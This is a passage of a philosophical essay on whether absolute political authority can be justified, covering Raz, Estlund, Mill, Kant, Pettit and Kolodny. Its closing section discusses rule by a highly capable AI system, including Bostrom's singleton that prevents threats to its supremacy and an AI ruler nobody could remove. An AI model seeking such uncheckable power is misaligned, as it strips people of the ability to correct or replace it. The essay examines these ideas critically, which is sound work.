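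Ordinary advice is a harder case for Raz. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that a client may do better by following her financial adviser's instructions than by choosing her own investments, yet she does not wrong the adviser by ignoring them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz could reply that the instructions apply only if she wants more money, and she need not want it, or that she is entitled to decide how to run her life. Both replies seem reasonable, and they also explain why the doctor cannot order her patient to eat vegetables. But they mean that knowing what would make someone better off often does not give anyone authority over that person.

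A tax office has a better claim. Suppose Anna ought to pay her fair share towards hospitals and roads. She cannot work out her share because it depends on what everyone else earns and pays. She would guess between 3,000 and 9,000 and, like most people, be tempted by the lower end. The office knows everyone's income and what the hospitals cost, and it sends her a bill for 6,000. Paying it will probably bring her closer to her fair share than guessing would. She should pay the whole 6,000 instead of averaging it with her own estimate, and it is hard to see why it would matter for her to choose the figure herself. Raz thought that getting people to act together in this way was a major, perhaps the main, source of political authority.

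### Where the authority stops

The same office would have no authority to tell Anna whom to marry. It would also have no authority to demand that she pay a bill it had raised to punish her village for supporting the wrong candidate, because paying it would not bring her closer to her fair share.

A government's authority can also differ from person to person. In Raz's examples, an expert on drugs may have no duty to obey the government about the safety of medicines, and a villager who has lived beside a river all his life may know better than any official how to look after it. If they do as well by following their own judgement, the government's orders do not help them. Raz therefore doubted that any state has all the authority it claims. He did not think this excused the villager from laws that work only if everyone follows them. The villager may know how many fish the river can spare and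 still need a common limit on each person's catch.

Hobbes's sovereign has a right to command everyone on every matter, and keeps it even when he governs badly. On Raz's theory, a ruler who helps his subjects in nine matters and harms them in a tenth has authority in nine at most. Only an extraordinary ruler would have authority over everything, since he would have to know better than each of his subjects about that person's own affairs. Even then, the independence condition would exclude some decisions, and he would lose his authority as soon as he no longer knew better.

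It is less clear whether a ruler's motives matter. Thomas Christiano imagines that the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. George is so incompetent that taking the job and following their orders would slow production. Obeying them would therefore help him do what he has good reason to do, so the normal justification thesis seems to imply that they have authority over him, which is absurd. One solution is to require that orders be based on the subject's own reasons, which the Nazis' orders are not. Raz presented this requirement, the dependence thesis, as a claim about how authorities should decide, but Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, counts it among the conditions for having authority at all.

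If Kirby is right, this is a problem for Hobbes's claim that a monarch's private interest is the same as the public's. Olson's stationary bandit builds a road when it will bring him enough tax. His subjects may be glad of the road, but he did not base his decision on their reasons, so he would fail this condition however well the road turned out.

An absolute ruler also has to serve his subjects better than other help available to them. *Instrumental Authority and Its Challenges*, a 2019 article on the laws of war listed on PhilPeople, argues that orders can help a person act rightly and still not bind her if, within certain limits, she could use a better means. A single subject cannot replace a king with a parliament, so it is uncertain how far this argument applies to absolute rulers. But the welfare premise sets a similar test, since it compares a ruler with every available alternative,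 not only with anarchy.

### Whether people can be trusted to judge the limits

A defender of Hobbes could start from Raz's account and argue that these limits would destroy the benefit of having an authority. Anna needs the tax office because she judges her own share badly. If she may ignore it whenever she thinks she knows better, she will do so when she is greedy or overconfident, which is when she needs it most. Her neighbours will expect this and hold back their own taxes. She would therefore do better to obey every order, since she cannot tell which ones are bad.

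This is a serious argument because it uses Raz's own reasoning. Rocchè, in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, classes the service conception with theories on which people should use an imperfect way of deciding because it gives the best results in the long run. On such a theory, the best way of deciding may be never to question the ruler.

Raz answered that people can recognise clear mistakes without going through the whole decision again. If someone adds thirty numbers, exactly one of which includes a fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong. That error may be very small, whereas an error of several thousand might go unnoticed until somebody repeats the sum. People can therefore follow a rule of obeying unless a mistake is clear, without reconsidering every order.

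Disobeying only the orders that seem clearly wrong works better than obeying everything if people recognise clear mistakes well enough. Suppose a ruler issues 100 orders, of which 90 are right, and a subject acting on her own judgement would be right 70 times. She does better by always obeying than by always following her own judgement. But if she disobeys 4 of the 10 bad orders because they are clearly wrong, and one good order by mistake, she is right 93 times. If she mistakenly disobeyed more than 4 good orders, always obeying would be better.

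Some people probably are bad at judging which orders to refuse, especially about their own taxes. But orders also differ in importance. In China in 1959, the villagers of Xinyang knew much better than the Party whether they could spare the grain it demanded. If they had been free to refuse, they might have refused some reasonable demands in other years and still been far better off.

More seriously, even if Anna should never decide for herself that the tax office has gone too far, it does not follow that nobody should. She could pay every bill unless a court cancels it. This rule is as easy to follow as "pay every bill", her neighbours can rely on it too, and her own greed does not affect the decision. A defender of absolute rule would have to show that a court would also judge too badly to be worth having. For the reason Kavka gave, Hobbes's regress argument does not rule out such a court.

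Raz's theory may require people to be able to judge who has authority. Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, wrote that "to exist authorities must be knowable", because people cannot reliably follow an authority they cannot recognise. Kirby finds passages in Raz's work both for and against requiring subjects to believe that a ruler meets the conditions. If they must believe this, a ruler whom they reasonably distrust has no authority over them. If they need not, a ruler may have authority over people who wrongly reject him and may lack it over people who wrongly accept him. The ruler's own opinion does not settle the matter in either case.

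### Knowing better and being the boss

The philosopher David Estlund asked in *Democratic Authority* (2008) what an expert could say to someone who replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He divided the case for rule by those who know best, which he called epistocracy, into three claims: that some political decisions really are better than others, that a few people know better than the rest which these are, and that their knowledge entitles them to rule. Estlund was willing to grant the first two but rejected the third.

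His reason was that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Even if some people are wiser than others, reasonable people will disagree about who they are. A Catholic bishop and an atheist economist are unlikely to recognise the same moral experts, and Estlund thought neither should have to be ruled by the other's choice of experts. Viehoff reports that critics doubt whether this requirement rules out every form of epistocracy, and whether there is a principled way to decide which points of view count. A Hobbesian could call every opponent of absolute rule unreasonable, and Estlund would need an independent account of reasonableness to reply.

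Estlund thought that people are sometimes subject to authority even when they refuse to consent to it. If a flight attendant tells a passenger to help the injured after a crash, he ought to do as she says, even if he refuses. Hobbes might say that people in a country close to civil war are in the same position. But the passenger should obey the attendant because somebody has to organise the rescue, and that reason gives her no authority over how he lives once the injured are safe.

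Viehoff objects that expert authority, which is supposed to make up for people's poor judgement, can do so only if they are better at recognising the expert than at making the decisions themselves. This objection does not depend on what reasonable people could accept. Suppose Anna makes the right choice 70 per cent of the time, a real expert does so 90 per cent of the time, and a confident fraud 50 per cent. If she picks the expert with probability *p* and the fraud otherwise, the person she follows is right 0.5 + 0.4*p* of the time. This is better than 70 per cent only if *p* is more than 1/2.

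Patients can recognise a good doctor fairly easily because they can see who recovers. Viehoff thinks that political rulers also need moral expertise, since they have to decide how much liberty to give up for safety, or how much the rich should pay to help the poor. A citizen can check someone's record on such questions only against her own considered views. A neighbour with different views will pick a different expert. Each might benefit from obeying the expert they picked, but a country needs most people to obey the same one.

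People could avoid this difficulty by obeying whoever holds a certain position, such as the eldest son of the last king, without asking whether he is wise. Children benefit from obeying their parents in this way. Viehoff doubts that it is worth doing in politics. One clear danger in a hereditary monarchy is that people will still agree to obey the king when a fool succeeds a wise one.

Viehoff treats whether expertise creates a duty to obey as a separate question from who should hold an office that already has authority. If a town needs a harbour master to direct ships, the captains should obey him because he holds the post, even if the town passed over a better candidate. On his account, voters may therefore prefer knowledgeable candidates, and a constitution may require judges to be lawyers.

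### Who would choose the guardians

Plato proposed in the *Republic* that specially educated guardians should rule. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the best-known modern criticism of this idea in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He argued that guardians would need to understand what is good for people, know how to bring it about, and want to do it. Dahl thought that very few people have all three qualities, and that technical experts often have only the second. A physicist may know exactly what a nuclear missile can do without knowing how great a risk of killing millions of people a government should take to deter an attack.

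Dahl also distinguished letting an expert make some decisions from giving up control of those decisions. A patient may let her surgeon decide where to cut, but she can still get a second opinion or cancel the operation. A people ruled by guardians could not take back control in this way. The analogy with medicine therefore supports delegating a great deal to experts, but not giving up the power to dismiss them.

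Even if suitable guardians exist, someone has to find them. If ordinary people choose the guardians and can replace them, the system is a kind of representative democracy. If ordinary people cannot be trusted to choose, it is unclear who can. *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (Watson, 2025) argues that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. Leaving the choice to experts for that reason would still require someone to choose those experts, and they may favour people who think like themselves. In practice, claimants to absolute power have mostly settled the question by inheritance or force, neither of which tests wisdom.

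Dahl also doubted that guardians would stay good, since power tends to corrupt. The Swiss experiments with leaders and followers give this worry some support.

Venice is probably the best historical example for the other side. A closed group of noble families governed it from 1297 to 1797, and for much of that time it was rich and free of civil war. No one outside the nobility could remove them. But the nobles had little trust in one another. They elected the doge, the head of state, for life, but did not let him open letters from foreign governments unless others were present, and in 1355 they beheaded a doge who had plotted to make himself prince. Venice suggests that a small class can govern well for a long time when each member is subject to the others' control.

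### The case for going by results

Richard Arneson thinks results alone should decide who rules, a view philosophers call instrumentalism. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he argued that a vote is a small share of power over other people, and that nobody has a right to such power for its own sake. Parents have power over their children because this is usually good for the children, and they can lose it if they abuse it. Arneson applied the same standard to voters and kings, so he held that people should have an autocracy if it would protect their rights and welfare better in the long run than a democracy would.

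This view has a good deal in its favour. A country that gave everyone an equal vote but let its children starve would have little to be proud of. Most democracies also let unelected judges overrule the majority, and people usually defend this on the grounds that judges protect rights. Still, some philosophers think Arneson leaves something out. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (Rondel 2012) argues that good outcomes cannot fully explain the authority of democratic decisions, and *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test of political legitimacy. If these arguments are right, even a ruler who never made a mistake could be open to objection.

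Jason Brennan begins his case against equal votes in *Against Democracy* (2016) by comparing voters to jurors. If a jury ignores the evidence and convicts a man because it dislikes his face, he has a strong complaint against anyone who enforces the verdict. Brennan thinks citizens have a similar complaint when ignorant voters choose the government that rules them. Because a single vote almost never decides an election, most voters have little reason to learn much before voting. He suggests countries could try giving extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge, or letting a council of well-informed citizens veto bad laws.

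Brennan can accept Estlund's point that knowing better does not make anyone the boss. He claims only that incompetence can disqualify people from having power over others. Estlund's other objection does apply to Brennan: the people who pass the test may share some bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good. If they were mostly rich, for instance, they might know a lot about taxes and still set them unfairly. Brennan replies that researchers could correct for this by asking voters about their income, sex and race as well as testing their knowledge, and then estimating what the whole public would choose if it were better informed. This might work, but whoever wrote the test and did the statistics would have a great deal of power, and others would need to check their work.

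Brennan's position is still far from Hobbes's. He would keep contested elections, constitutional limits and the separation of powers, and his council would add another check on the government. His principle also counts against most absolute monarchs, who inherited their thrones without passing any test.

### The cost of uncorrected mistakes

Instrumentalists also have reason to reject absolute authority because even good rulers make mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good policy does 10 units of good a year, a bad one does 10 units of harm, and each lasts twenty years unless somebody changes it. An expert ruler picks good policies nine times in ten, and nobody can overrule him. On average, each choice produces 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 200, or 160, units of net good.

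Suppose a court or an electorate can replace a bad policy with a good one after four years. The bad policy then does 40 units of harm and its replacement does 160 units of good, for a total of 120 instead of −200. The expert's average rises to 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 120, or 192. Even a government that chose well only seven times in ten would average 176 with correction, which is more than the expert achieves without it.

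Hobbes would say that assemblies also overturn good decisions. If the court or electorate wrongly replaces a fraction *q* of the expert's good policies with bad ones after four years, the average falls to 192 − 288*q*. The check is still worth having if it replaces fewer than one good policy in nine. A ruler who noticed and reversed his own mistakes just as quickly would not need this check, but he would first have to hear about them. When Peng Dehuai told Mao about Mao's mistakes, Mao dismissed him.

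Checks are worth less when delay is dangerous, and checks made after a decision are worth less when a mistake cannot be reversed. If a court takes four years to condemn a war, its ruling cannot undo the deaths. An instrumentalist might therefore want a body that must approve a war beforehand, and a single commander once it begins. The Roman republic did something similar in emergencies by appointing a dictator with very wide powers, normally for no more than six months.

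If people could be certain that a ruler was wise and would remain so, Arneson's view might favour giving him unlimited power for life. But they would have to be certain before they gave him the power, and would need the same assurance about everyone who succeeded him. If they turned out to be wrong, they would have no right to take the power back.

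## What may be wrong with a ruler who does only good

Even if people could be certain that their ruler was wise, wanted only their good and would never change, Raz and Estlund would still ask what gives him a right to command. Immanuel Kant, John Stuart Mill and Philip Pettit thought that such a ruler would harm or wrong his subjects in some way just by having this much power over them, however safe and prosperous they became.

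### Kant on paternal government

In the second part of *Theory and Practice* (1793), subtitled "Against Hobbes", Kant imagines a ruler who is as benevolent towards his people as a father towards his children. The ruler decides what will make his people happy, and they depend on him being kind enough to want them to be happy. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism" because it treats adults as children who cannot tell what is good for them and leaves them with no rights.

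Kant's reason is that law should restrict each person's freedom only so that everyone else can have the same freedom, as a law against assault does. He thinks happiness cannot be the basis of law, because people disagree about what it is and often change their minds. If a ruler who loves quiet closes the taverns to make his people happier, he forces his own idea of happiness on the drinkers. Kant thinks the ruler has no right to do this even if he is correct about what would make them happy, so Kant rejects the welfare premise directly.

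Almost nobody wants to starve or be killed, though, and a ruler could limit himself to preventing such evils. Kant accepted some of this, since he let the ruler promote prosperity, for instance by restricting imports, when the state needed it to hold together and defend itself. His objection therefore does not apply to much of what Hobbes's sovereign does. Hobbes expected subjects to choose their own homes, diets and trades wherever the law was silent. But he also wrote in chapter 30 of *Leviathan* that laws should keep people from hurting themselves through rashness, as hedges keep travellers on the road. Kant would not have accepted that purpose.

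A more direct reply to Kant is that people may reasonably prefer safety to choosing for themselves. A woman who has spent three years fleeing from one army to another might gladly let a ruler choose her town, her job and her children's school if it meant that nobody would shoot at them again. It would be unfair to accuse her of the laziness and cowardice that Kant, in an earlier essay, *A response to the question What is Enlightenment* (1784), blamed for most people's willingness to live under guardians. He also argued in *Theory and Practice* that nobody can give up all her rights by contract, because the contract would take away her right to make contracts and so cancel itself. But losing the right to make further contracts does not cancel one already made, just as a man who spends his last coin has still paid for what he bought.

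Kant's principles suggest a better answer, which is that she can make this choice only for herself. Her neighbour may have lived through the same war and still want to choose his own work. If the ruler chooses for both of them, he treats the neighbour as a child. She can also take the ruler's advice about jobs and schools even if he has no right to enforce it. She does need a state to protect her from armies, but Kant's state also does this. The reply therefore succeeds only if a ruler cannot keep the peace without running people's lives. Hobbes explained why a ruler must control soldiers, taxes and preachers, but not why he must choose anyone's job.

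Kant was much closer to Hobbes on resistance. He forbade rebellion even against a tyrant, and his argument was almost the same as Hobbes's regress argument. But Hobbes also claimed that a sovereign can do his subjects no injustice, which Kant found "quite terrifying". Kant held that subjects have rights against their ruler but may not enforce them, and that their only safeguard is "freedom of the pen". A ruler who means well can wrong them only through error or ignorance, so he should want them to point out his mistakes in print. Mao's officials knew about the famine but had no such freedom.

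Kant also thought that a paternal ruler becomes a despot by trying to make people happy in his own way, and that his subjects rebel because they want to seek happiness in their own way. If Kant was right, a ruler's kindness could help cause the war that Hobbes wanted to prevent. Yet Kant did not reject absolute monarchs altogether. The political theorist Robert Taylor argues that Kant always supported enlightened absolutism as a stage from which the monarch himself would lead his people to democratic self-government.

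### Mill's good despot

The English philosopher Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), attacked the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He pointed out that such a despot would have to know what was going on in every district and every branch of the administration, with only twenty-four hours in a day, or at least be able to pick out the few people he could trust to supervise the rest. Mill then supposed that such a despot existed and asked what would become of the people under him.

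Mill thought the subjects of a good despot would become passive. Few people take the trouble to think about a question if their conclusions will make no difference. Under a despot, almost nobody can influence public decisions, so most people would stop learning about them. They would still manage their households, and some would study science or train as administrators. But most would understand public affairs only as well as someone who has never handled a tool understands carpentry. He also expected their sympathies to shrink, because people who can do nothing for their country stop caring about it.

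For this reason Mill considered a good despot more harmful than a bad one, at least in a country "at all advanced in civilisation". He thought that nearly two generations of fairly mild rule under Augustus, the first Roman emperor, left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against his harsher successor, Tiberius.

Mill's objection, unlike Kant's, is about welfare. Kant thought a paternal ruler wrongs his subjects even if they are happy, whereas Mill thought they are worse off than they appear. Imagine two countries with the same incomes, lifespans and crime rates. In one, people serve on juries and town councils, and in the other, officials decide everything. Mill would say that people in the first country are better off because they have developed judgement and public spirit, which he counted as part of a good life. If he is right, the despot fails by the welfare premise's own standard.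 A defender of absolute authority can therefore keep the premise and dispute Mill's account of what despotism does to people.

Mill relied on sweeping claims about history rather than careful comparisons. Singaporeans became very well educated under a government that voters were unlikely to remove, and people can also develop their judgement by running businesses or bringing up children. Brennan pointed out that, by Mill's own reasoning, voters in a large democracy also have little incentive to think. Mill hoped people would learn from jury service and parish offices, where an ordinary person's decisions do matter. His argument is therefore strongest against a ruler who decides everything, and weaker against one who leaves villages and towns to manage their own affairs.

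Mill considered a good despot who also allowed a free press and elected councils. He predicted that people would form their own opinions and that sooner or later most would oppose some policy. If the despot gave way, he would in effect be a constitutional king. If he did not, he would have to crush the opposition or face a lasting conflict that he would eventually lose. Educating people would cause the same trouble, because it makes them want to control their own lives. Mill probably overstated how inevitable this is, since some authoritarian governments have ruled educated populations for decades.

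### Peoples Mill thought unready

Mill thought some peoples were not ready for self-government. He worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India, and in *On Liberty* (1859) he called despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided it aimed to improve them and succeeded. The Fraser Institute's *Mill's Considerations on Representative Government* (2023) quotes his remark that a people "may be unprepared for good institutions". Mill added that making them want such institutions is part of the preparation.

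Uday Singh Mehta, in *Liberalism and Empire* (1999), argues that liberals such as Mill treated Indians much as parents treat children, the kind of rule Kant had objected to. Jennifer Pitts, in *A Turn to Empire* (2005), criticises Mill for crudely dividing the world into civilised and barbarous peoples. Mill's exception also fits badly with his own argument. If despotism makes people passive, it is a poor way to prepare them to govern themselves. The despot also decides when they are ready, and wanting to keep power gives him a reason to decide that they are not.

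India's later history counts against Mill too. In the 1951 census, four years after nearly two centuries of British rule ended, only about 18 per cent of Indians could read and write. That winter India held a general election in which all adults could vote. Apart from 21 months of emergency rule in the 1970s, Indians have chosen their governments at elections ever since. So British rule did little to improve most Indians' literacy, and they turned out not to need that improvement before they could vote.

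### The slave with a kind master

Mill also noticed that a lenient despot's subjects could never forget that he might take back their liberties, so they would be "legally slaves" of an indulgent master. The philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of freedom around a similar thought, and Robert Sparrow has since applied it to rule by AI. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit traced the idea to the Romans, who used the image of a slave with a kind master. If the master lets the slave work, marry and travel as he likes, nobody is interfering with him, so he would be free if freedom were just the absence of interference. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly not free, because he can do these things only with his master's permission.

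In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit gave three conditions for one person to dominate another:

1. He has the capacity to interfere with the other person.
2. He can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference would affect certain choices that the other person is in a position to make.

Pettit (2026) explains these terms in *Domination and Subordination*. A person interferes with a choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving someone about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. His power is arbitrary if nobody checks it, even if he uses it wisely. The choices that matter most are basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. An employer who can dismiss workers for their political opinions dominates them in their speech, even if he lets them say whatever they like.

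An absolute ruler meets all three conditions however well he behaves, so his subjects are not free. Pettit (1996), in *Freedom as Antipower*, had already objected that defining freedom as non-interference makes it compatible with rule by a benign dictator.

Pettit still thinks people need a state, because without laws the strong would dominate the weak. But he thinks the people must control it, and he suggests a test for whether they do. If the government builds a prison beside a woman's house, she should have good reason to regard this as tough luck and not as a sign that those in power are hostile to her. She does if she shares equally in controlling the government and its normal procedures would have led to the same decision anyway. Under an absolute ruler, she can rely only on his good character.

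A Hobbesian will ask who controls the people once they control the government. Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny similarly object that a people strong enough to check the state could dominate any one of its members. Pettit replies that some groups can make new plans, while others can only carry out plans they already have. Drivers act together to avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but these rules give them no plan for attacking cyclists. In the same way, voters can dismiss a government without being able to act together against one neighbour.

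This is a good answer to the regress argument because it shows how people can check a ruler without becoming another ruler. It is less reassuring to minorities, because voters can elect a party that promises to persecute them. The people's control of the government therefore needs limits too.

### Whether only the likelihood of interference matters

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer agree that a slave with a kind master is less free than other people, but they explain this without appealing to domination. *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy* attributes to Carter the view that others make people unfree by closing off their options or combinations of options. The slave may be able to insult his master, and able to visit the market, but not to insult his master and then visit the market. His master has closed off that combination even if the slave never tries it.

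How much freedom the slave loses then depends on how likely his master is to stop him. Suppose he could otherwise perform 100 combinations of actions. If his master is 30 per cent likely to block any given one, the slave can expect to have 70. If the chance is one in a thousand, he can expect to have 99.9 and is hardly less free than anyone else.

*Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) retells Kramer's best-known example, the gentle giant. The giant is strong enough to rule a whole community but has no wish to interfere with anyone, so he goes to live on a nearby hill. Pettit's theory appears to imply that he makes people unfree by living there, which seems odd. But an absolute ruler, unlike the giant, makes laws and punishes people who break them. On Carter and Kramer's view, even a good ruler's laws would reduce freedom in some ways, just as any other government's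 do.

Pettit has argued that if a low risk of interference were enough for freedom, a slave could make himself free by flattering his master. Carter and Kramer have a strong answer, because a slave who must flatter his master has lost the option of behaving differently. Pettit also holds that being under someone's power is a concern in itself, however unlikely that person is to use it. Probability still matters in his view, since Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, say that institutions should make it as likely as possible that people are free from domination.

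The two sides differ most about an imaginary ruler who is certain to do only good. Carter and Kramer would say that his unchecked power takes away almost no freedom. But real subjects cannot be certain that their ruler will do only good, so Carter and Kramer also have reason to want checks that make interference less likely. They could do without such checks only if the ruler's character were at least as reliable as a court.

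### Inferiority instead of lost freedom

In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) gives a different explanation of what is wrong with having a master. He thinks people object to ranking beneath someone else. James Wilson (2024) explains in a review of the book that Kolodny imagines an ideal state that gives people everything they could claim from it and uses force only in ways they could not object to. Kolodny thinks the state's power over them would still need a justification because some people would stand above the rest. People's interests and their rights against force cannot explain that need.

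Kolodny objects to only some differences in rank. A flight attendant can give passengers orders, but only about a few things and only until they leave the plane. He calls limits like these tempering factors. An absolute ruler's power has none of them, because it lasts, covers everything and is hard to escape.

Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, calls Pettit's idea of domination an "unstable amalgam" of two concerns, social rank and protection from interference. He also argues that Pettit's theory makes domination inescapable, since a large enough group of neighbours could always band together against anyone. Pettit replies that a group that might form in the future does not yet have power over anybody. Icardi suggests another reply, based on Dorothea Gädeke's work. Gädeke thinks domination requires power that comes from the structure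 of society, whereas a mugger who catches someone alone in a park has only momentary power. An absolute ruler has structural power, so he still dominates his subjects under both replies.

Pettit tests Kolodny's theory on Torvald and Nora from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife. Pettit argues that if inferiority were the only problem, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well disposed towards Nora and regretting his power, with no change in the law. This would be a serious weakness in the theory, but Kolodny has a partial answer. He counts a person as inferior if she feels grateful to a more powerful one for using his power kindly. Nora might well feel this, and so might the subjects of a good king. The king also has to use his power to govern, so on Kolodny's view he would probably remain their superior however kind he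 was.

Kolodny thinks that only individual human beings can be someone's superior. The state as a body therefore cannot rank above its citizens, although the people who run it can.

### When the alternative is civil war

If a people had to choose between a good absolute ruler and civil war, none of these objections would be a good reason to choose war. Kant forbade rebellion even against bad rulers because he feared the "terrors" of anarchy. By Pettit's standard, civil war is likely to be worse than a kind king, since it leaves people at the mercy of whichever armed men arrive next, who are far more likely than the king to hurt them. Someone stopped by a soldier at a roadblock also has as much reason as any king's subject to object to being an inferior.

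Mill accepted a temporary dictatorship in "extreme exigency", provided that the dictator used his power to remove whatever kept the nation from being free. His objection matters more the longer such rule lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year under free government is worth 10 to a typical subject, a year under a good despot is worth 8 because people become passive, and a year of civil war is worth −20. Over a three-year war, she loses 84 compared with staying under the despot. She then gains 2 a year under free government, so she needs 42 years of it to make up the loss. She might not live that long, and many civil wars do not end in free government.

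The objections can decide the matter when less is at stake. If a limited government kept the peace as reliably as an absolute ruler but left people 1 per cent poorer, with no other difference in their welfare, the welfare premise would favour the absolute ruler. Kant or Pettit could reasonably answer that 1 per cent is too small a gain to justify making people live at someone else's discretion. Somewhere between this case and civil war, the danger becomes great enough to outweigh their objections, but neither gives a formula for finding that point.

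Under absolute authority, the ruler also has the final say on how close civil war is. Even a good ruler could honestly overestimate the danger for decades. Syria's rulers, who were not good, declared a state of emergency in 1963 and kept it for 48 years, citing the conflict with Israel. They lifted it in April 2011, a few weeks after the start of the protests that grew into a civil war.

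## Rule by a highly capable AI system

Millions of Syrians fled civil war to other countries. No common power stands above those countries, and Hobbes thought people could live without one because each sovereign keeps his own subjects at work. But a future weapon might let one government, or one angry person, ruin everybody else, and then the whole world might need a common power. One candidate is a highly capable AI system, meaning one that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, including governing. A superintelligent system would be far better than any person at nearly all such work.

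### A single power over the world

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively controls major matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly machine that nobody was strong enough to thwart. Such a machine might keep the peace and leave people to run almost everything else, so that they hardly noticed it.

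Rule by a highly capable AI system has the same appeal as Hobbes's sovereign. Two states may both prefer hospitals to missiles and still build missiles because neither trusts the other, and a power above them could end the race. But as Bostrom put it, "All the eggs are in one basket." When one state ruins its economy, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and its reformers can copy a more successful neighbour. None of these remedies would exist under a bad singleton (a single world power with no rivals), which might also last forever if its surveillance were good enough.

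In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom later gave a more urgent reason to want such a power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If anyone could have made a bomb from a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery, no government could have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass.

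Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

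Punishment would not deter those few. Bostrom finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. If each could destroy a city and police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, the rest would still destroy at least eight cities. He therefore imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck, software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officers step in before an attack. It would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Some authority would have to supervise governments too, since a state that refused to watch its citizens could endanger all the others.

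Much of this is Hobbes's reasoning applied to more powerful weapons. He observed that the weakest person can kill the strongest, and here the weakest person can destroy a city. As in Hobbes's argument, fear of a few people is enough to make everyone insecure. Bostrom also considers a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first. Two peaceful states that had it would be in the same position as the two farmers.

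But Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should have absolute authority. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and says it gives only one reason for stronger policing and global governance, which other reasons might outweigh. The powers it supports are also narrow. Police would need to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, and a world authority would need to settle disputes that could end in devastation, but neither would need to control schools or churches. He suggests designing the surveillance to work only with the permission of several independent bodies, which Hobbes would have called dividing the sovereign's powers. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving in the direction Bostrom describes and warns against relying too much on governance.

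Such powers may be hard to keep narrow. A camera that can detect a bomb in a kitchen can also detect a political meeting there, and Bostrom admits that building the system risks totalitarianism even if nobody intends it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) also suggest in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that people might prefer to develop AI in a way that gives one actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world in an emergency. That actor would have an absolute ruler's power even if it had little legal authority.

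The hypothesis does not require a machine to rule, since people could give the orders and use AI only to watch the cameras. Someone who wants the machine to give the orders must think it would use such power better than people would.

### Hobbes's premises with a machine in charge

The anarchy premise does not depend on who rules, because replacing a king with a computer does not change how safe people would be without a common power. Nor does it make the welfare premise easier to defend, since a subject could still ask why good results give a machine the right to command her.

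Absolute rule by a highly capable AI system might collapse less often than absolute rule by people ever has, which would affect how it compares with limited government. A king grows old, his heirs quarrel, and his ministers plot to replace him. An AI system could outlast any king and do much of its ministers' work itself. If the system governed badly, though, its durability would be a disadvantage.

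Rule by an AI system changes the interest premise most. Mao's officials lied to him about the harvest, but an AI ruler could estimate it from satellite images without asking them. Olson's stationary bandit takes half of what his subjects produce because he wants the money, but an AI system need not seek wealth for itself. The two most common failings of human guardians, ignorance and greed, might disappear.

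Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, disputes the first of these gains. He rejects the assumption that AI could take charge of politics if only it had better data or more computing power. His position seems too strong if it means that a machine could never govern, but it is plausible for some political questions. A satellite can show how much grain a village has, but not whether the villagers would give up some of it for a quieter life, which they may not know themselves until they have discussed it.

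A ruler with no private interest also has no private reason to treat people well. Hobbes's king needs subjects who can pay taxes and fight, whereas an AI ruler with enough robots would need nobody. People's welfare would depend entirely on the system's aims, which would have to be right from the start if nobody could change them later. A system that aimed only to prevent violent death, which Hobbes feared most, might succeed by keeping everyone locked indoors and make their lives miserable.

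Somebody also has to decide which aims are right. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes two complaints about leaving this to experts: their choice may serve the public badly, and they may impose their values on people or dominate them, which would be wrong even if the results were good. Finding better experts would answer only the first complaint.

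Fear of rebellion restrains Hobbes's sovereign because people are roughly equal. Any king has to sleep, and a few determined subjects can kill him. They could not kill a superintelligent system that ran on thousands of computers and watched every subject. Hobbes considered a ruler like this in chapter 31 of *Leviathan*. He wrote that if any man had had "power irresistible", it would have given him the right to rule everyone at his own discretion, and nobody would have needed to set up a sovereign by consent. Hobbes thought God rules by this right and could therefore justly afflict Job, who had done nothing wrong.

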